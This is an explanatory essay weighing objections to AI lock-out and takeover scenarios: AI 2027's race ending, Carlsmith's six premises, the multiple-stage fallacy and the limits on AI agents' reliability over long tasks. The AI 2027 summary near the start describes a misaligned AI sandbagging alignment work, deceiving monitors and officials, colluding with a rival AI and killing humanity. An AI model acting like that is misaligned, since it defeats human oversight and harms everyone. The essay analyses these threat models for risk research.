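# Objections to AI lock-out scenarios: physical friction, rival humans and rival AIs

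## The lock-out scenario and the assumptions it needs

Lock-out is a state in which humans can no longer influence the main decisions about their future and cannot regain that influence. Several published scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) end this way. Critics answer that a lot would have to go wrong at once: extremely capable AI systems, institutions that trust them deeply, and developers who have failed to control the systems' goals. They also point to obstacles outside the laboratory, above all the slowness of physical work and resistance from other people and other AI systems.

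Lock-out differs from extinction because it can begin while everybody is alive and even prosperous. It also differs from a temporary loss of control. If an AI agent copies itself onto servers its developer does not own, the developer loses control of it, but regains control if engineers find and delete the copies a week later. Rule by a few humans who command obedient AI systems is also a separate danger. Most people might find such a regime just as hard to remove, but some humans would still be making the decisions, and the AI systems would be working as their owners intended. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) similarly distinguishes people weaponising powerful AI from people losing control of it, and lock-out belongs to the second category.

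A lock-out would usually result from an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over society against the will of the humans who held it. The usual explanation for a takeover is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a large neural network by rewarding the outputs they like, instead of writing its goals into it directly. They then study its behaviour and guess what it has learned. Alignment is "weak" when nobody has reliably prevented misalignment, and a weakly aligned system may still behave well in every test. To take over, a misaligned system would also need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Without that lead, it would have to bargain with its opponents or hide from them, or they would defeat it.

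### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) puts these pieces into a story, told with specific dates, about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It splits into two endings at a committee vote. Humans keep control in the "slowdown" ending and lose it in the "race" ending, which runs as follows.

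OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Progress on algorithms becomes only four times faster, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other bottlenecks remain. With Agent-4, in September, progress becomes about 50 times faster.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded real honesty only where graders could check the answer. It cares about research progress and its own influence, and treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. Monitoring picks up signs of this. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to its network, which suggests it had been sabotaging them, and probes of its internal activity repeatedly flag thoughts of deception and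 takeover. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. In October, with DeepCent only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. By December 2027 cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress have access to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives very good advice, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately gave it no power to hypnotise anyone. They describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

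The rival AI systems make their deal in two stages. In 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each side's AI warns its own military about the other side's terrifying new weapons, and the American generals agree to take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort. The arms race then drives an industrial build-out. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive regulation. Agent-5 directs human construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. In the second stage, a public treaty in 2029, both countries agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which has the distorted goals of both earlier systems.

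For a while, most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people who have lost their jobs collect a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that the remaining humans are obstructing its expansion. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

Humans lose their last chance of control about two and a half years before they are killed. At the end of 2027 Agent-5 has no robot army, and humans could probably still shut it down if they tried. Whether that already counts as lock-out depends on how strictly one reads "cannot regain". Humans first lose control by trusting the AI, and the factories, which human workers help to build, later make the loss irreversible. An objection about slow factories therefore applies to a later stage of the scenario than an objection about gullible officials, and if that objection is right, humans have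 more time to notice.

### How the forecasts have moved

The title *AI 2027* refers to the single year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their median forecasts were later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 at publication in April 2025. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035.

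In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In April, after coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90%. It also counted a clear miss. In the scenario, China's leadership merges the country's AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but as far as the project's forecasters could tell, this had not happened.

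The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

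All these numbers concern capability. Nobody has published a comparable track record for the scenario's other assumptions, such as how quickly a general staff would defer to an AI adviser. A forecast that is right about capability could be quite wrong about these assumptions.

### The links

The race ending depends on seven links.

1. The AI systems are capable and reliable. They carry out long plans that nobody can rehearse, and they make few mistakes that give them away. Agent-5 and its successor keep up their deception for more than two years.
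2. They obtain physical means. Physical friction, the time, materials, experiments and labour needed to turn a plan into a result in the physical world, has to be low enough for robot production to reach a million a month within about a year.
3. Institutions trust them. Institutional trust is the willingness of governments, armies and companies to let AI systems act without effective human checks, whether from confidence or from dependence. In the scenario it ends up delivering hard power, the ability to compel others by physical force.
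4. Human rivals fail. Trailing companies lobby for regulation too late, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and China offers major concessions for a treaty. None of it works. The leaked memo is close to a warning shot, a visible failure or attack that falls short of catastrophe and could prompt people to act, and the response to it is a committee and some quick fixes.
5. AI rivals fail or collude. In a multipolar world, one in which several states, companies or AI systems hold comparable power, another AI system might expose or resist the first. Agent-3 does report Agent-4 but cannot keep up with it, and DeepCent-2 joins the other side.
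6. The leading systems are misaligned, and stay so through every attempt at repair.
7. The loss is permanent. No later accident, revolt or falling-out among the AI systems gives humans their influence back.

Other writers divide the argument differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, uses six premises. The list also covers only one scenario. Kokotajlo and his co-authors explored other branches while writing it, and if one step of the race ending fails, other routes to the same outcome may remain. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, would not require a secret pact or a single seizure of power.

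### Defenders and doubters

*The Problem* (2024) bluntly argues that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. It makes five claims: AI capability has no ceiling at the human level; superintelligent AI would very likely behave as though it had goals; those goals would very likely be the wrong ones; building such a system would therefore be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe.

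MIRI supports its first point partly with hardware, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and partly with history. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. This is a striking example but a favourable one, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which lets a program practise at enormous speed without acting in the world. Nobody can rehearse a coup or a new factory that way. MIRI's fourth point also combines in one step most of what *AI 2027* divides among physical means, trust and the failure of rivals. Anyone who already accepts that superintelligence would find some way through will see little need for that detail, but most of the objections are about it.

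Some defenders work at the AI companies. According to Axios, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous as AI development. The AI Futures Project, which had previously described the race, has now proposed a way out of it. Its July 2026 plan, previewed in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from the laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries. The last measure suggests that the group does not think rivals will inevitably fail.

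Doubters tend to concentrate on one or two of the assumptions. The AI researcher Ege Erdil questions how fast AI capabilities will arrive. In a conversation published in late November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They also disagreed about misalignment, particularly about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem rather nice. Among critics of *AI 2027*, Kaveh focuses on experiments, factories and supply chains, and Steckler on whether armies and governments would hand over control.

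Even people who share the scenario's pessimism have criticized the gap it assumes between competitors. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *thoughts on ai 2027*, called it very wrong to assume a front-runner with everyone else three or more months behind, because researchers change employers and take ideas with them. In a later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month.

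Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) catalogue the wider dispute in *Why They Disagree*. They used a set of language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast. They sorted each premise by type, compared optimists with pessimists, and grouped the arguments into 143 causal mechanisms. Seventy belong to the debate over existential risk, and the rest concern jobs and human relationships. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled chains of reasoning without reservation.

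About two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk concerned forecasts or causes, while 19% concerned current facts and 11% concerned values. The opponents mostly want the same outcome but expect different things to happen, so new evidence should in principle change some of their minds. Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually, countermeasures to keep pace, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to hold a lasting decisive advantage. Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure allows no second attempt. They disagree about the scenario's assumptions on capability, AI rivals and permanence.

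Physical friction is not as prominent. In Koçak and colleagues' summary, the leading optimistic arguments are that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which ten speakers argued, and that AI lacks the drives that would motivate harm because people design it and it did not evolve. Neither concerns factories, materials or laboratory time. The ranking measures how often guests on one podcast made each argument. Koçak and colleagues did not try to judge whether any of the arguments is sound, so an obstacle that few guests mention could still be the one that prevents a lock-out.

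## Multiplying the probabilities of many steps

The race ending requires seven steps, and a reader could think each one likely but still doubt the ending. Steckler calls this "compounding unlikelihood". If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all seven is 0.8^7, or 21%. At 90% per step it is 48%, and at 50% it is below 1%. To think the ending more likely than not, a reader has to give the steps an average probability of about 91% or higher.

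Arguments of this shape are conjunctive: their conclusion holds only if every step is true. A disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to work, so each extra route makes its conclusion more likely. Defenders of the lock-out scenario often reply that their argument is disjunctive, or at least much less conjunctive than critics assume in their calculations.

### The chain rule

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For three events it reads:

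P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

"P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, the chance of B in cases where A has happened. Suppose a commuter's first train is late on 20% of days, and she misses her second train on 20% of days, mostly because the first one is late. If she misses the second train on 90% of the days when the first is late, both happen on 18% of days. Multiplying the two 20% figures would wrongly give 4%.

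The rule is exact for any events, related or not. Nobody in the dispute denies it, but people disagree about which probabilities to use and whether the conclusion requires every step on the list.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of this dispute is about an estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith estimates the chance that by 2070 misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. The AI he considers outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power over people would do for it. He splits the argument into premises and gives each a probability, assuming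 the earlier ones are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. His doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the same work.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
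5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 5.1%. The running product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four and 5.4% after five. Most of the objections to lock-out bear on premise 5, where a single estimate of 40% covers physical means, trusting institutions, the failure of human and AI rivals, and permanence.

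With low and high guesses for every premise, Carlsmith's overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He called the product a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. He also had two reasons to suspect that he was too worried: predictions this specific usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with had taken it up because it worried them.

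In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other four numbers already gives 9.9%. In 2025 Oxford University Press published a shorter version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, in an essay collection. It keeps the six premises and the 2070 date. The philosopher David Thorstad restates the premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) but explicitly drops the conditions, treating each premise as a separate claim. This doesn't affect his challenge to an assumption about power-seeking that supports both the third and fourth premises, but Carlsmith's multiplication depends on the conditions.

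### Two replies: Soares and Lifland

Nate Soares of MIRI thought 5% far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he worked from a three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix: someone can build the systems by 2070 (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). That version also comes to about 5%. Soares put the three at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%.

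Soares's 77% is the chance that the systems arrive by 2070 and then destroy humanity's prospects. Of the remaining 23 percentage points, 15 are the chance that the systems do not arrive by then. If they do arrive by 2070, his numbers imply a 90% chance of catastrophe. He also had in mind a slightly different class of system from Carlsmith's, and suspected that 77% was still too low.

Soares's figure is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on timing, 2.7 on alignment, and almost 5 on whether misaligned systems would succeed. So the largest gap is on the step where factories, armies and rivals matter. Soares thinks that a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very probably be able to kill everyone, because that would take only a little more ability. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this and said he was considering a higher number for premise 5 to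 reflect the connection.

Soares also argues that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. At 50% each, six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5% lies suspiciously between them. Soares caught himself doing the same thing when he filled in all six premises off the cuff, and his own total fell from 77% to 69%.

Carlsmith answered that some arguments really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument into exactly as many steps as it has independent requirements. He thought three premises were close to the minimum here, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail at it. This seems right, but it does not justify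 the particular numbers, and his later revision moved a small part of the way towards Soares.

Soares also showed that multiplying probabilities can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Moderate-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his own estimates. Carlsmith reasonably objected that humanity might survive even if one of these conditions isn't met. Pessimists make the same kind of objection when they argue that catastrophe might not require every step on a list.

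Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a related complaint. Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe comes about, but Lifland wanted to ask how humanity reaches a position where catastrophe is very unlikely, much as a board game player looks for winning positions. The difference matters because there may be many developers. A reader of Carlsmith's premises tends to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and to wonder whether it would take over. Safety requires that no developer releases a system that does. If twenty developers each independently run a 5% risk of releasing one, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%, which will seem absurdly high to a reader picturing a single developer.

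Carlsmith thought that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that his report could have stressed the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. Lifland replied that one can ask which states are stable without asking which are ideal.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
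| 1. Systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Very damaging power-seeking | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Lifland and Carlsmith agree exactly on the first and last premises, but their final estimates differ by a factor of six. None of their differences on the premises in between is extreme, but all are in the same direction, so they compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Rohin Shah, who assigned probabilities to the same premises for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, got 3%, and later thought 4% was more accurate. Shah called the difference between his figure and Carlsmith's tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

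### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares was applying an idea from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI. The multiple-stage fallacy is the mistake of reaching a misleadingly low probability for an event by splitting it into many steps and underestimating how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the collaborative explanation website Arbital, explains the fallacy with Yudkowsky's main example.

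In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

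Arbital grants that a low forecast in advance may still have been reasonable. Silver more likely went wrong in the later stages. If Trump survived the first four stages, he was a much stronger candidate than most people thought in 2015, and the chances for the last two should reflect that. Keeping Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and using the market's 75% for the last two combined would have given 4.7%, about three times the product of his six numbers.

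Yudkowsky traces the fallacy to several habits. People forget to condition on earlier stages, or they do so but update too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than experiencing one. They also overlook other ways of reaching the same result, though in the version quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky adds that this did not seem to matter much in Silver's case. Finally, people prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look improbable. Those who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk, because high probabilities look rash when written down. The market's 75% required roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then survive the convention.

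Yudkowsky goes too far when he advises never reasoning this way and calls it "a doomed methodology." One nomination cannot show that a 2% forecast was wrong, let alone that the method always fails. Carlsmith points out that a bias in one way of estimating does not make another way better, and that guessing the total directly has biases too.

### Five ways out, and a reply

The same argument arose again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares make MIRI's case for expecting extinction. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

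Bulldog lists five ways in which humanity might escape, each conditional on the failure of the ones before:

- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%);
- ordinary training, in which people reward the behaviour they like, turns out to be enough (70%);
- researchers find better methods that work (70%);
- a near miss frightens people into shutting the systems down (60%);
- the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

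Catastrophe happens only if all five fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Bulldog thinks this makes a misaligned superintelligence more likely to kill you than a car crash is, and he wants far more work on alignment.

He also anticipated the accusation. He says he conditions explicitly on the earlier failures, and that his stages differ from Silver's. A candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, but an AI that has turned out misaligned might still be caught in time or defeated. He also points out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

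Harms replies that saying "I am conditioning" doesn't mean one has actually conditioned the probabilities. Bulldog defends his numbers partly by taking an outside view, treating each step as an ordinary controversial claim about which one should be moderately unsure. Harms shows where this leads with a deliberately silly example. Suppose someone divides the next hundred years into single years and decides that 99% sounds like a modest estimate of the chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century.

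Harms also objects to the first item. Bulldog's 10% covers the whole future and includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. MIRI wants such a ban, and Harms thinks it perverse to take comfort from the chance that people will heed the warning. The objection is partly about what the number is for. A forecast should include a possible ban, but someone deciding whether to support a ban needs the risk without one. Dropping the first item entirely raises Bulldog's estimate slightly, to about 2.9%.

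Harms overstated how far Bulldog's position is from expert opinion. He called it more extreme than the average expert's, but a commenter pointed to a large survey of AI experts whose median answer was 5%, and Bulldog's estimate is not far below that. Harms mostly criticizes the steps rather than offering a rival total, and he says he detests the habit of comparing people's overall probabilities of doom.

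The strongest evidence against Bulldog's arithmetic is that he uses the same 70% twice. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing aligned AI, then gives better methods the same chance in the worlds where ordinary training has failed, even though alignment has proved harder than he expected in those worlds. If better methods had a 40% chance there, and a successful shutdown had a 40% chance instead of 60%, his total would triple to 7.8%. Nothing in the exchange shows that these lower figures are right, but the total is sensitive to even small adjustments for bad news.

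### Dependence, missing routes and the number of steps

Three separate faults tend to go under the one name of the multiple-stage fallacy, and each needs a different repair.

Treating dependent steps as independent can make an estimate badly wrong even when each probability is sensible. Suppose a takeover requires getting past five obstacles, and success at each depends mostly on how capable the leading AI is. There is a 30% chance that the AI is capable enough to get past each obstacle with 95% probability. Otherwise, it gets past each with 30% probability. Its average chance of getting past each obstacle is about 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. The correct answer is 23%, because nearly all the risk comes from the case in which the AI is highly capable and would probably get past all five.

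Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. If people can see that an AI system is misaligned, armies and governments become less likely to trust it deeply. Multiplying the overall chance of misalignment by the overall chance of deep trust would then overestimate the chance of both.

Leaving out alternative routes is a separate error that better conditional probabilities do not fix. If five independent routes lead to the same disaster and each has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If the routes are mutually exclusive, it is 50%. If all five depend on the same condition, so that they succeed or fail together, it is 10%. Adding routes can also inflate the estimate, since someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each 10% with little evidence gets 65%.

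Harms names several routes that Bulldog's list handles badly. One power-hungry AI among many obedient ones might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that can't be defended against. People might also lose their influence gradually, or give up what matters to them to keep pace. He also mentions deliberate misuse, which Bulldog counts separately at about 8%. Misuse matters to the book's thesis, but it doesn't add to the probability of lock-out if some humans remain in charge.

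Engineers handle such mixtures with a fault tree, which works back from an accident through its causes, joining them with "and" where the accident requires all of them and "or" where one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016) and Sotala (2018) applied disjunctive and fault-tree analysis to AI catastrophe. Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu follows them in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk's tree describes a takeover within minutes to a couple of weeks. For this to happen, a superintelligent agent must exist, must already have the crucial knowledge or acquire it quickly, and must quickly turn that knowledge into control. The knowledge and control must be enough for a catastrophe, and the agent must misuse them at once.

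The "or" raises the step's probability. If there is a 30% chance that the agent already knows enough, and otherwise a 20% chance that it learns fast enough, the step has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. A plain list that required fast learning in every case would have put it at 20%. Luuk acknowledges that the tree is limited to the question of speed. Ruling out fast learning has no bearing on a takeover that lasts for years, like the one in *AI 2027*.

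The number of steps is the easiest part of the calculation to manipulate. Harms gets a 63% risk over a century by applying a 99% chance of safety to each year. Applying the same 99% to each decade gives a risk of under 10%, though changing the interval doesn't make the world any safer. Carlsmith's premise 5 can be manipulated in the same way. If it is split into physical means, trusting institutions, human rivals, AI rivals and permanence, each part must be about 83% likely for the product to match his 40%. A cautious reader who gave each part 60% would get 8%, which would reduce Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5% to 1%. The reader may be right about each obstacle, but "probably" can mean either 83% or 60%, and choosing one over the other changes the estimated risk fivefold.

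### How a good story hides its joints

An argument is just as conjunctive when its steps are not listed. In the discussion of his draft report, Carlsmith said that leaving a claim whole can obscure how many things must be true for it to hold. Psychologists call a related mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed event more probable than a plainer event that includes it. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from the Biden presidency. "Kamala Harris will become the next president" could not be less likely than "Joe Biden will be removed from office and Harris will become president", since his removal was only one of the ways she might have become president. Many people find the longer sentence more convincing because it includes a reason.

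*AI 2027* can lead its readers into this error, even if its authors did not make it. The leaked memo, the 6–4 vote and the treaty of 2029 make the ending easier to believe, but each one lowers the probability that events will unfold in exactly that way. Most of these details are not necessary for lock-out, so it would be just as wrong to multiply all their probabilities and conclude that lock-out has a one-in-a-million chance. Readers have to work out for themselves which details are essential.

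Abstract arguments can also leave out steps. People often argue that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad argues that even if power would be useful to many agents, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, and still less that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A defender of the argument can answer that training may fail to give AI systems such scruples. That may well be true, but it is another step that the short version of the argument leaves out.

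### What a fair decomposition must do

A fair decomposition starts by specifying a single outcome and a date. Carlsmith estimates the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070, Bulldog that of catastrophe from misaligned AI at any time, and Luuk that of takeover within weeks. These are different events, so comparing the percentages shows little about who is more worried.

A forecaster also needs to account for what they would have learned by each step. Before estimating the probability that "the generals hand over control", they should imagine a world in which an AI system has already deceived its developers for a year, and ask what else must be true in it. If one hidden factor affects several steps, the forecaster should estimate it as a separate step. Carlsmith suggested this in his reply to Soares, using Silver's example. If Trump's skill as a campaigner affects every stage, the forecaster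 should estimate that skill directly and allow some chance that he wins without it. For lock-out, the obvious factors to estimate this way are how capable the leading AI system is and how competently governments respond.

The forecaster should also divide the same event in more than one way, including Lifland's division into the things that safety requires. If the answers differ by at least as much as Soares's 77% and 69%, the spread roughly measures how much the format affects the answer.

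Finally, the calculation has to include alternative routes to the same outcome. In the seven links of the race ending, physical means and institutional trust are partly alternatives, because an AI system that armies obey does not need its own weapons factories at the start. Showing that robot factories would take ten years to build therefore closes one route to hard power, but the system could still gain it through the generals. The delay would matter on that second route too, because for those ten years the system would still depend on people who could change their minds.

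## Limits on the reliability of current AI systems

A takeover like the one in the race ending would be a very long task with few chances to recover from a mistake. Agent-5 and its successor deceive two governments for more than two years, and one clumsy lie to the wrong official might have ended the plan. Today's AI systems still make many mistakes, and critics doubt that any successor could go that long without a fatal one. Even a system that performs extremely well at each step could have almost no chance of completing all of them.

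Suppose a plan has 500 steps, the system gets each one right 99% of the time, and any single failure ruins the plan. The chance of success is then 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But this result is very sensitive to the error rate. At 99.9% per step the plan succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 95% of the time.

### The half-life model

Researchers can't count the steps in most real tasks, so they measure a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates time horizons by running AI agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and fitting a curve to the results. It has also paid people to attempt most of these tasks.

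Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a very simple formula for the curve. He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of success is then:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's 50% horizon, h, is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. It works like the half-life of a radioactive element, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon completes a 16-hour task a quarter of the time and a 24-hour task an eighth of the time. The longest task an agent can complete with probability p is h × log2(1/p). For 99% reliability this is 0.0145h, or about 7 minutes for an agent with an 8-hour horizon.

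If a takeover plan amounts to a year of skilled work, or about 2,000 hours, then under the formula an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 2^−50 chance of success, which is less than one in a quadrillion. An agent with a one-year horizon would fail half the time. To succeed 99% of the time, an agent would need a horizon of 69 years.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that every mistake is final. If a system makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes before they do any harm, a 500-step plan succeeds 61% of the time, compared with 0.7% if it corrects none. If it corrects 99% of them, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. Ord took the good fit of his formula as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

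People seem to do better. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. At a constant risk of failure, they would have completed 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the constant-risk figure as 6.25%, but doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the gap is wider than he thought.) The testers may have been better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also points out that they may have differed in ability, in which case the best of them would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

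Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026 in favour of a more flexible formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk per minute is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for humans. For an agent with an 8-hour horizon, the two versions compare as follows.

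| | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min |
| Longest task at 90% success | 1 h 13 min | 21 min |
| Longest task at 99% success | 7 min | 25 s |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

The revision makes agents look worse on short tasks and much better on long ones. The agent with a 40-hour horizon now has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of completing the year-long plan, instead of less than one in a quadrillion. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both extend a curve far beyond the tasks anyone has tested. Estimates for short tasks also depend on which curve is used. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

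It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. If half the tasks suit an agent and half do not, and its risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, almost all its successes on long tasks will come from the half that suits it. Its average success rate will therefore fall more slowly than the simple formula predicts, even though the risk does not change during any task.

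Repeated attempts can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. If the risk falls during a task, the equivalent single task should be longer than two hours. In Zhao's estimates for the leading models in METR's data, the equivalent task is only about 1.3 to 1.4 hours long, which suggests that the risk rises. None of the models showed clear evidence of a falling risk.

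This could mean that errors compound, or that long tasks are harder for AI than the time humans take to complete them would suggest. Zhao's result also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm and, in METR's newer data, on how METR obtained the human completion times. To settle the question, someone would have to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

### The latest time horizons

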